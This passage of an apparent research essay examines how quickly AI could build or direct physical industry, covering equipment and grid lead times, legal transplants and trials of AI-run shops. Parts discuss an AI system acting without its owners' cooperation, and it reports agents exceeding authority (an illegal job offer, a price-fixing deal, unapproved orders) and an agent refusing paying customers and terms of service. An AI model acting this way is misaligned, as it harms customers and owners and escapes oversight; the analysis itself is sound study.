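The figure of 10 to 20 years is a judgement that assumes today's pace of building and learning. AI that was much better than people at running experiments might speed up both. But the dependence exists in late 2026, and it is greatest for a system that acts without the owners' cooperation. With their cooperation, the system would face something like the five to seven years TSMC needs for a new generation. Without it, the system would be in a worse position than SMIC, which has a government's support, thousands of engineers and working fabs.

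## How long does it take to build mines, power plants and factories?

TSMC takes years to produce each new generation of chips, partly because it has to invent the technology. Mines, power stations and car factories mostly use established technology but still take years to complete. They are a better test of the claim about time, because less of the delay comes from missing knowledge.

### Current lead times

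The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply, has measured many of these waits because AI data centres need a lot of electricity quickly. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) covers electrical equipment and grid connections, and its older reports on critical minerals (2021) and electricity grids (2023) cover mines and solar farms. The data firm S&P Global found a slightly longer average wait for mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 than the IEA had found for the previous decade.

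| Project | Usual lead time | Where the time goes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 16–18 years from discovery | Over 12 years of exploration and studies, then 4–5 of construction | IEA's minerals report; S&P Global |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years from order to delivery | Mostly a queue for a place in the factory | IEA |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years from order to delivery | A queue, then months of manufacture and testing | IEA |
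| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | A queue for engineering studies, then permits and construction of new lines | IEA |
| Nuclear reactor | Roughly 5–7 years from first concrete in China, 10 at Vogtle | Construction, after years of licensing | Project dates |
| Solar farm | 1–5 years | Permits and the grid queue; construction often takes about a year | IEA's grids report |
| Large factory | 1–3 years; about 2 for a chip plant | Construction, then installing and adjusting machines | Tesla's project dates; IEA for chips |

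The figure for mines includes years of work before construction. For the first 12 years or so, a company drills, tests samples, works out whether the mine would pay, applies for permits and raises money. It may also leave a deposit alone for years because prices are low. Fortescue, an Australian company in a hurry to sell iron ore to China, built its first mine, with a port and a long railway, in a little over two years.

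Vogtle's Unit 3, a nuclear reactor, took about 15 years from licence application to operation. Its owners applied in March 2008 and received the licence four years later. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactor in March 2013 and loaded fuel in October 2022. About nine months of testing followed before the unit entered service. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* lists reactor delays as one reason why world nuclear generation is growing more slowly in 2026.

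Queues matter most for solar farms and electrical equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

Customers may wait a long time for a product that is quick to make, because the factory has to fill earlier orders first. If a factory has a backlog of B orders and finishes μ a year, a new customer waits B/μ years. The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. If makers had been receiving and filling 100 orders a year, and orders then rose to 170 a year while output stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 70 turbines a year and the wait would lengthen by 0.7 years every year. A buyer might pay to go to the front, but everyone behind would then wait longer. To shorten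 the wait for the whole industry, makers would have to produce more turbines.

### What holds up a gas power station

Engineers plan large projects with the critical-path method. They list the tasks, how long each takes and which ones have to come before it. The project can't finish before its longest chain of dependent tasks, so its length is

T = the largest total, over all chains, of the times in the chain.

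That longest chain is the critical path. Speeding up a task on any other chain doesn't bring the end forward at all.

In this example, the developer of a gas power station orders the equipment and requests a grid connection on the first day. The waits for the turbine, transformer and connection fall within the IEA's ranges, and the other times are round numbers for illustration.

| Task | Months | Has to follow | Could more knowledge or labour shorten it? |
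|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 18 | – | Design, yes; permits, only if officials decide faster |
| Foundations | 6 | Design and permits | Mostly, but ordinary concrete needs about 28 days to reach its rated strength |
| Turbine, queue and manufacture | 60 | – | Little, until the maker or its suppliers expand |
| Shipping the turbine | 2 | Turbine | Hardly, because it weighs hundreds of tonnes |
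| Installation | 8 | Foundations, shipping | Yes |
| Transformer | 30 | – | Little, for the same reason as the turbine |
| Grid connection | 60 | – | Studies, yes; new lines still need land, permits and equipment |
| Commissioning | 4 | Installation, transformer, connection | Partly |

1. The turbine's chain takes 60 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 74 months. The chains that begin with the connection, the design and the transformer take 64, 36 and 34, so T is 74.
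2. Suppose extremely capable people halve the time for design, permits, foundations, installation and commissioning. T falls only to 68 months, because the turbine still arrives in the sixth year.
3. Suppose instead that the turbine maker has a free place and needs just 18 months to make the machine. The turbine's chain drops to 32 months, but the project still takes 64 because of the grid connection.
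4. If the grid operator also provides the connection in 24 months, T falls to 36 months.
5. Halving the same tasks as in step 2 now saves four more months, and then the transformer is the last thing to arrive.

Siemens says it finished three very large gas power stations in Egypt in 27.5 months, between 2015 and 2018. Demand for turbines was weak elsewhere, so Siemens had spare factory capacity. The Egyptian timeline suggests that perhaps half or more of today's lead time for such a station is spent waiting.

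A supplier's expansion has a critical path too. A turbine maker that wants to double its output needs buildings, machine tools, trained staff and special castings for the blades, and the foundry that makes the castings may have to expand first. Knowledge can sometimes help builders avoid a task that it can't speed up. They can have concrete sections cast elsewhere while permits are pending, or replace one large turbine with many small engines that factories already make in volume. Those engines usually burn more fuel for the same electricity.

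### The fastest builders

Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December. The company counts 168 working days, or about eight months, from permits to finished plant. The authorities wanted the factory and moved quickly on permits and power, and Chinese banks lent much of the money. The factory was built to make a car that Tesla already produced in California. At first only about 30 percent of the parts came from Chinese suppliers, so production could start before a local supply chain existed.

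Tesla's next two car factories took longer. The German one opened in March 2022, about two years after Tesla cleared the site. Tesla built it under provisional permits, and environmental groups went to court. The Texas factory faced fewer such obstacles but still took about a year and a half from groundbreaking to the first cars, so permits explain only part of Shanghai's lead. The pandemic and new manufacturing methods probably slowed the later plants too.

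Some AI data centres have gone up even faster. Elon Musk's xAI says it built one in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia processors. It started with an empty factory building, bought chips that TSMC had already made for Nvidia, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. Local opponents disputed whether the turbines could run without permits. The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, found that the total capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. That is a doubling time of less than a year with ordinary construction methods.

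The most famous fast builders are the American shipyards of the Second World War, which made 2,710 plain cargo vessels called Liberty ships. The first took 244 days, and the average later fell to about 42. One yard launched a ship in under five days, partly for publicity, after building large sections in advance. The yards repeated one design and welded the hulls, which took less time and skill than riveting. They also did much of the assembly away from the slipway, which shortened each ship's critical path.

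Economists long treated these yards as a textbook case of workers learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found that much of the apparent learning came from new equipment that the yards kept installing. Some of the speed also came from lower-quality work, and a number of hulls cracked. So physical capital explains a good deal of the speedup in the best-known example of know-how cutting production time.

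Aircraft took longer, even for Ford. The company began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and completed its first bomber there in the autumn of 1942. It did not approach the planned rate of one an hour until 1944. Ford had money, priority for materials and more experience of assembly lines than almost anyone, but aircraft and most of the workers were new to it.

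None of these builders had to create its own suppliers. In wartime the government gave them priority for steel and machine tools and stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed factories and workers. Such measures can redirect an industrial economy quickly, but they require one that already exists. Priority also becomes less useful as more projects receive it, because they have to wait for each other.

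### Why AI data centres can't grow faster now

Money is no longer the main limit on data centres. The IEA reports that the leading data centre companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026, to $715 billion. Yet the agency barely changed its forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030, because equipment shortages had worsened.

The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice the 2025 figure (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency says growth is being held back by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By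 2030*, 2026). Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, considers the grid a worse bottleneck than AI chips. The agency counted 93 large AI sites with a combined projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, enough to strain power supplies as much as adding another Great Britain would.

Memory suddenly became scarce. AI processors use stacked, high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. Manufacturers are building new factories, but each takes about two years, so the shortage will probably last until at least late 2027. Until then, the industry can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. Packaging, the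 stage that encloses the finished chips and connects them to power, had been a constraint in 2025.

The Texas grid has the most detailed public record of large users waiting to connect. Their requests, about three-quarters of them for data centres, totalled 63 gigawatts in December 2024, 130 gigawatts four months later and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, so the queue overstates how much power they need. The queue still causes delays because the operator has to study how each serious request would affect the grid.

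Many American data centre developers hope to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. The newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers worldwide have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6. A site that relies on its own gas generators needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in load, and its turbines come from the same crowded factories. Data centre companies also had agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, but the IEA expects the first of these only around 2030.

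Equipment makers could end the shortages by building many new factories, but most are cautious, with some reason. An American boom in gas power collapsed in the early 2000s and left turbine makers with capacity they couldn't use, and a fall in AI spending could do the same. *The IEA Weighs in* predicts a modest expansion of existing factories and few new ones. Opposition from residents also blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

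### Which delays are physical

Knowledge and goodwill can't eliminate every delay. Concrete has to harden, heavy machines have to be shipped overseas, and a wafer spends about three months in a chip factory. For most projects, these steps add up to months. Excavation, assembly and testing take longer. More machines and better planning can speed them up, but only so many crews can work on one site at once.

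Shortages of turbines, transformers and memory physically limit what buyers can install today. They also reflect manufacturers' past decisions not to expand production, and should ease if manufacturers come to believe that demand will last. The IEA expects the constraints on data centres to loosen after 2030.

Governments can change permit and queue rules. About 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Up to 1,600 gigawatts of these could be connected soon through rule changes and technology that gets more out of existing lines. One such rule change lets a data centre connect early if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. Dropping other rules, such as reactor licensing, would have greater downsides. An AI company can't suspend any of these rules, so it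 has to wait like everyone else unless a government decides otherwise.

The time claim therefore describes the present well but is too strong as a claim about what is possible. Well-supplied builders have finished car factories and data centres in less than a year. For mines and large power stations, the fastest builders here needed about two years, even with experienced contractors and a supplier ready to deliver. None of them came close to finishing in weeks. A builder without suppliers would be much slower, because it would have to build a foundry, then make the castings, and then build the turbine.

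## Can laws and political institutions be moved into a new society?

The system of government that makes a power station wait for permits also makes it possible to build one. A developer can borrow because lenders expect courts to enforce repayment, and can start digging because a land registry records who owns the site. Like machines, these institutions take a long time to build, and they decay without maintenance. Anyone can copy a bankruptcy statute in a day, but it works only if judges can apply it, officials carry out their rulings, and most people expect everyone else to comply.

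Lending shows how much those expectations matter. Suppose two societies have the same lending statute, and lenders in both want an average return of 5 percent and recover nothing from borrowers who default. If lenders expect 95 percent of borrowers to repay, they have to charge 10.5 percent interest (1.05/0.95 − 1). If they expect only 70 percent to repay, they have to charge 50 percent, which few ordinary projects can afford.

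### The transplant effect

Most countries copied or inherited their formal law from Europe, so their history gives some idea of how well written laws work in a new society. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard sorted 49 non-socialist countries by how they first acquired a comprehensive legal system, usually in the nineteenth century.

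| Group | Countries | Basis for the classification | Examples | Shareholder protection on paper | Creditor protection on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 10 | Developed its law largely at home | France, Britain | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Receptive transplant | 11 | Adapted foreign law to local conditions, or had a population that already knew its principles | Japan, Australia | 3.27 | 1.91 |
| Unreceptive transplant | 28 | Neither | Colombia, India | 2.89 | 2.58 |

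The scores in the last two columns measure the content of the statutes. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so the unreceptive countries had laws about as good as those of the other countries.

Berkowitz and colleagues then measured "legality", or how well the law works in practice. They combined ratings from 1980–95 of the courts' efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. The resulting index, L, runs from 8.5 to 21.9, and the equation that fits it is

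L = 16.7 − 3.0U − 2.1F + 4.3M

U is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, F is 1 for a country with French-style law, and M is 1 for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Unreceptive transplants score 3.0 points (0.7 standard deviations) lower than otherwise similar countries. Receptive transplants do no worse than the countries that wrote their own law.

In a second equation, each point of legality is associated with a 0.329 increase in the logarithm of income per person. A loss of 3.0 points would then reduce income to 37 percent (e^(−0.99)) of what it would have been. By this estimate, Colombia, with an income of $1,400 per person in 1994, would have had about $3,785 if it had adapted its law.

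Berkowitz and colleagues' explanation is that people need to understand the ideas behind a rule to apply it. Even with a ban on stealing, people must decide whether overgrazing a common pasture counts as theft. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. Colombia copied a Spanish commercial code almost blindly. It dropped the requirement for state approval of new corporations while most of Europe still had one, then reintroduced it decades later, after most other countries had relaxed theirs.

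The researchers classified countries by judging their history, and they already knew which ones had ended up well governed. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the influence of receptiveness is hard to separate from that of OECD membership. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all became rich despite counting as unreceptive. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because British settlers already knew British law. The settlers brought the law with them, much as John Hughes's workers brought ironmaking to Donetsk.

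### Where settlers survived

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, argues that where disease killed most Europeans, few settled, and the colonizers set up institutions to extract wealth. Where Europeans could live safely, they built institutions that protected their own property. Both kinds lasted after independence.

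Rich countries can afford better courts, so a simple correlation between institutions and income is weak evidence that institutions raise income. To get around this, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used the death rates of early settlers in 64 former colonies. Where the logarithm of the death rate was one higher, protection against expropriation was on average 0.61 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the logarithm of income was 0.57 lower. If the old death rates affect today's income only through institutions, one more point of protection raises the logarithm of income by 0.57/0.61, or about 0.94, which multiplies income by roughly 2.6.

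Bad mortality data would undermine this calculation, because the ratio becomes unstable if the true link between deaths and institutions (the 0.61) is close to zero. In a comment on the original paper, the economist Albouy (2012) pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned death rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The data also mixed the death rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign. When Albouy corrected these problems, the link was no longer robust and the estimates became unreliable.

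Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped almost 60 percent of the sample, including all of Latin America, and had coded the campaigns inconsistently. An earlier version of the reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), reported that limiting the influence of extreme death rates strengthened the result. The three economists won the Nobel prize in 2024. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, relays a colleague's view that many economists still doubt the data, the strength of the link and the choice of sample.

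Even with perfect data, it would be hard to separate the effect of the settlers' institutions from that of their skills. They brought schooling and trades as well as a preference for property rights, so low death rates could have raised incomes through human capital. The study is better evidence that the settlers established something valuable and long-lasting than that their institutions in particular were responsible.

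### Japan and Russia

Japan is the best-documented successful importer of law. Berkowitz and colleagues date the process from 1868 to 1899. The government reorganized the courts in the 1870s, and Western law entered gradually through individual cases before Japan had a complete code. Early drafts of the civil code followed French law, but the final version relied mainly on German law and left room for Japanese custom. Japan was also translating foreign technical books in these decades. The translations were ready to use once finished, but the codes needed years of work by courts.

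Even Japan made mistakes. In 1872 it imported the American system of national banks, and from 1876 it let them issue paper money. According to Mitchener, Shizume and Weidenmier (2008), in *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?*, the early monetary institutions led to unsustainable inflation, and the government founded a central bank in 1882 to take control. (It had also printed money to put down a rebellion in 1877, so the American design deserves only part of the blame.)

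Foreign lenders paid little attention to most of this. Sussman and Yafeh (1998), in *Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk*, studied the interest rates on Japanese government bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914. The rates responded immediately to Japan's adoption of the gold standard in 1897, but not to the central bank or the constitution. Japan's treaty with Britain in 1902 and victory over Russia in 1905 helped it borrow more.

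The effect of the gold standard is disputed. Mitchener and colleagues used more complete bond data and found little sign that it made borrowing cheaper. The historian Schiltz, in *Money on the road to empire* (2011), adds that so many political and legal changes coincided in 1897 that the effect of any one is hard to isolate. Bond prices are also a narrow test. They show whether investors in London expected the Japanese government to pay them, which has little to do with whether a merchant in Osaka could enforce a contract. Sussman and Yafeh also allow that institutions may have improved Japan's credit in the long run.

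Investors sometimes respond more to a trusted outsider's approval than to the reform itself. In *The Price of Power*, Kalyanpur describes Julia Gray's 2009 study of countries applying to join the European Union. Their borrowing costs fell mainly when the EU formally accepted that they had completed a set of reforms. A new institution can apparently gain some credibility from the approval of an established one.

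Russia had good laws on paper but far less success. Berkowitz and colleagues write that by the late 1990s it had imported the most sophisticated company law in the former Soviet region, yet violations of shareholders' rights were systematic. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova, who had supported rapid privatization, tried to explain why in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000). They write that Russia had no effective means of stopping managers and controlling shareholders from diverting company assets to themselves. It also sold its largest enterprises cheaply to people they call crooks, who used the proceeds to corrupt the government further and block reforms that might have restrained them. Punitive taxes and organized crime made honest business even harder.

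A well-written law still has some value. *Law and Credit Constraints in Transition Economies* (2012), which used a survey of over 4,000 firms in 21 countries, found that both the written law and its enforcement affected whether firms could get bank loans. Small firms had the most difficulty where both were weak.

Language models could help with the problems that come from ignorance. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that countries should either borrow law from a place with similar traditions or invest heavily in legal information and training before they adopt it. A model could compare codes, find clashes with local practice and explain a new law to every shopkeeper, which might shorten a process that took Japan three decades. But people who understand the law may still have good reason to think that judges take bribes.

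### Clean water

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes this point about public services. Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like. A new one fails to appear because other people stand in the way:

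- Residents object to paying more for their water.
- Unions at the water utility fear that automation will put their members out of work.
- Local businesses oppose having the streets dug up for new pipes.
- The finance minister would rather spend the money elsewhere and has no way to raise more in tax.
- In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" profit from selling cheaply bought water at a huge markup, and will use violence against anyone who interferes.

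A superintelligent machine might understand all of this, Fukuyama writes, but would have no way of overcoming it.

That conclusion is too strong for some items on the list. If AI made pipes and treatment plants much cheaper, residents and the minister would both pay less. Better planning could keep most of a street open during the work. Fukuyama also says that a city lacks an implementation plan, and an intelligent adviser can improve such a plan. It might include payments to workers who lose their jobs. But a plan would not disarm a mafia, and the workers would have to believe that the city would keep paying them.

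People can overcome such obstacles, as they did in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia. In 1993, after years of war, the city's water utility lost about 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft and served about a quarter of residents. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, disciplined corrupt staff, raised prices in stages and made powerful customers pay. By about 2010, the utility lost about 6 percent of its water and served about 90 percent of residents.

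The engineering was ordinary, as Fukuyama would expect. Phnom Penh stood out because the director had political support, control over staff and budgets, and foreign donors to pay for new pipes. The reform also covered only one agency, and anyone could check its results by turning on a tap. Cambodia did not need to fix its courts first. An AI adviser could have found leaks and spotted false bills sooner, but someone with authority would still have had to dismiss the staff and disconnect the customers.

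### Using institutions that already exist

One reply to Fukuyama is that an AI system doesn't have to found new institutions if it can use existing ones. This is a good answer wherever those institutions work. A company in Ohio that starts running its factory with AI still has the same courts, land registry and police, and its AI system can act through contracts that the company signs. Like any new firm, the system benefits from centuries of legal development without having to repeat it.

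Firms can even use another country's legal institutions from abroad. Companies in countries with weak courts often agree that English law will govern a contract and that arbitrators in London will settle disputes. But a creditor who wins in London still needs officials in the debtor's country to seize a warehouse there, so the arrangement works best where those officials are already fairly reliable.

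The reply is weaker for Fukuyama's cities, where the existing institutions are part of the obstacle. To the extent that it does work, the AI system depends on institutions that people control. A company that relies on the courts has to obey their orders, get its permits and pay its taxes, and legislators can change the rules.

### Would an automated economy need fewer institutions?

Another reply is that much of the law exists to deal with people. A workforce of machines needs no pensions, schools or employment tribunals. A single owner running the whole supply chain could also replace many contracts with direct orders, as large firms already do internally.

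Lawyers have tried to design rules that need little enforcement. In *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law*, Kraakman and Black proposed company law for emerging economies that would let large outside shareholders protect themselves with little help from courts. One of its rules is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a single board candidate. If a board has N seats, anyone with more than 1/(N + 1) of the votes can be sure of winning one. With nine seats, that takes just over 10 percent, whereas under ordinary voting a 51 percent owner can fill all nine.

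Kraakman and Black helped to draft Russia's 1995 company law along these lines. The results were disappointing, but insiders had already taken control of many companies by the time the law came into force, so it is hard to tell how much the law was at fault. Still, the rule protects nobody if managers refuse to count the votes. Kraakman and colleagues concluded in 2000 that institutions to control self-dealing were central to successful privatization.

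Contracts between machines have the same weakness. Software can hold a payment and release it when a sensor reports that a load of steel has arrived. If someone has tampered with the sensor, or the alloy is wrong, somebody has to decide who is at fault and make them pay. AI systems that work for competing owners would have much the same reasons to cheat as their owners do. Cheap cameras and logs can record nearly everything a factory does, which could settle many disputes about facts, but someone would still have to recover stolen goods.

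A single owner could avoid most disputes inside its own network but would still need secure rights to land, ore and power lines, which other people also want. It would also need police or its own guards to protect its plants from theft and sabotage. A private force strong enough to do without the police would probably bring the owner into conflict with the government.

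## Could AI systems direct existing industry instead of rebuilding it?

An automated network under a single owner would need its own land, permits and guards. Existing firms already have all three, so an AI system might be able to use industry by placing orders with them, without building or seizing anything.

People constantly direct industries they could not rebuild. They pay, contract with or persuade those who have the know-how, and don't need to acquire it themselves. China's pen makers supplied most of the world's ballpoints without knowing how to make the ball. Apple buys chips from TSMC factories that it doesn't own and couldn't run. Government ministers commission warships without knowing how to build them.

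Timothy B. Lee used Hayek's point about scattered knowledge to argue that no single AI system would take charge. But Hayek also explained how buyers manage without that knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users around the world use less of it without needing to know why. A commenter on Lee's essay at Understanding AI suggested that an AI system of roughly human ability could earn money by working fast and without rest, then pay or persuade people to act for it. One reply was that persuasion would take an AI system about as long as it takes anyone else, and that a company would notice a stranger asking its staff oddly specific questions. That is a good objection to an AI system trying to get trade secrets, but it could buy a company's products without knowing them.

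### What an order requires

1. The system needs money and a way to pay. Banks have to identify their customers, so the account will belong to a person or a company.
2. The contract has to bind somebody. AI systems generally have no legal identity of their own, but nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can conclude a contract for the person or firm using it. That user normally answers for the software's mistakes too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.
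3. Suppliers must be willing to sell and have capacity to spare, which makers of large gas turbines currently lack.
4. Workers need an employer who can pay them and comply with labour law.
5. Somebody has to check that the goods match the order. A café can count its eggs, but a pen maker has to know which properties of the steel to test. Buying a product therefore takes some of the maker's knowledge, though much less than making it does.

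### Ten times the output without robots?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) describes a stage of "AI-directed human labour" that would come before robot factories. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so an AI system could watch them work and advise them on the spot. The system could also improve the process across a whole factory and coordinate scattered crews on a complicated project. None of this needs better robots, so in principle it could spread quickly. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

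| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better-guided workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People move to physical jobs as AI takes over office work |

The three factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

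The factor for guidance assumes that advice can bring average workers up to the level of the best. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who received suggestions from a language model. The agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the newest gained most. AI also seems to have helped novices only modestly in the Active Site laboratory trial. Both studies used models that are now old, so the gains could well be larger today. But some of the gap between workers comes from strength and dexterity, which advice can't pass on. The pay range is weaker evidence, because a labourer on $26 an hour may simply live in a more expensive city.

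The best test of the factor for management is an experiment in which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to large weaving firms near Mumbai (*Does Management Matter?*, 2013). Every plant in the experiment got a month of diagnosis, and a random group of 14 then got four months of help with 38 ordinary practices, such as servicing looms before they broke and recording the causes of defects. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants than the owners in the control group.

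Many of the owners had not known about these practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. AI could supply that information cheaply. The owners were also reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, which limited the growth of even well-run firms. When the researchers returned in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The most common explanations were that a manager had left or that the directors lacked time. An AI manager wouldn't leave in this way, though the owners would still have to trust it.

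A gain of 17 percent is far short of the 200 percent that a factor of 3 implies. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet training gained more, but only over decades. A factor of 3 also looks unlikely in the United States, where Klenow's figures imply that raising a firm from the 10th percentile of its industry to the 90th would less than double its output. It is more plausible in India, where the gaps between firms are wider. Top firms also tend to have better equipment and better-guided workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the same gain twice.

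The increase in manual workers has some precedent, since American manufacturing employment grew by more than half between 1940 and 1943. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects something similar once AI can do all cognitive work. He thinks investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, idle factories would restart, and more people might crowd into factories while the boom lasted. Prices of physical goods would rise at first.

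As the bidding for machinery suggests, Davidson and Hadshar's multiplication also leaves out the machines. In the development accounting formula, better management raises A, while better guidance and more workers both raise labour, which has an exponent of 2/3. If the machines stayed the same, the three factors would multiply output by 3 × (2 × 2)^(2/3), or 7.6.

| Factors for guidance, management and number of workers | If machines increase in step with labour | If the stock of machines stays the same |
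|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar: 2, 3 and 2 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Measured gains, with twice the workers: 1.15, 1.17 and 2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Many factories could add night shifts, though chip plants already run day and night, so the right answer may lie between the two columns. The lower row combines results from an early AI assistant and five months of human consulting. It is not a forecast, because much more capable systems should do better. A tenfold increase looks too optimistic on this evidence, but even doubling physical output with the existing machines would be an enormous change.

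### Shops under AI management

Much of the evidence on AI systems that direct people comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. The company reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

| Business | Model | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops in Anthropic's offices, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | – | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
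| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | $60,000 left after five months |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini | About $21,000 | No profit by November 2026 |
| Fifteen online businesses, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | $1,000 each | All lost money in 77 hours |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the clearest success. An earlier version of its AI office shopkeeper had lost money, partly by giving staff discounts. Anthropic then gave it newer models and records of what it had paid for its stock. It also required the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times before making a quote, which was one of the most effective changes. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less, because that agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

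The shopkeeper still made mistakes that could have led to legal action against a real firm. It agreed with the chief executive to fix a price for onions months ahead, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. People checked its purchases, delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

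Luna, the agent at Andon Market, has more authority. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved beforehand. But Luna lost track of its own attendance policy while one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

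Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an SFGATE report that the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running Luna, its AI. Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund have wondered what is missing. According to *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, Backlund said in the spring that Luna could do each task separately but might lack "a strategic element".

The café's agent, Mona, was good at dealing with suppliers and officials. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at daily management. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs thought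 it was forgetting earlier orders as they dropped out of the text the model could process at once. InternetUA (2026) adds that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and told a barista to expect an event for 150 people that nobody had planned. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

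The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which used some of the best models available in late 2026. Three models each started five businesses, and each business had a bank account, a debit card and a website. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports a total of 12 sales, $826 in revenue and $2,742 in losses, not counting the cost of running the models.

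Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, mainly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally. Finding somebody to sign was also a problem, because Astra would not accept websites' terms of service for a business and asked for human help 21 times.

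These losses are weaker evidence about AI's ability to direct industry than they may seem, because new businesses often lose money, the test lasted only three days, and no human founders ran businesses under the same rules for comparison. The models do well in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. But real customers are harder to predict than simulated ones, and some try to cheat.

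The trials also require the agents to earn money by finding something strangers want to buy. A company that already has money and knows what it wants could give an agent the easier job of buying it. Mona's record suggests that suppliers will already deal with such an agent, though someone should check its orders. An AI system without a wealthy owner would first have to earn its own money, which these agents have failed to do.

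### Agents that shop and hire for people

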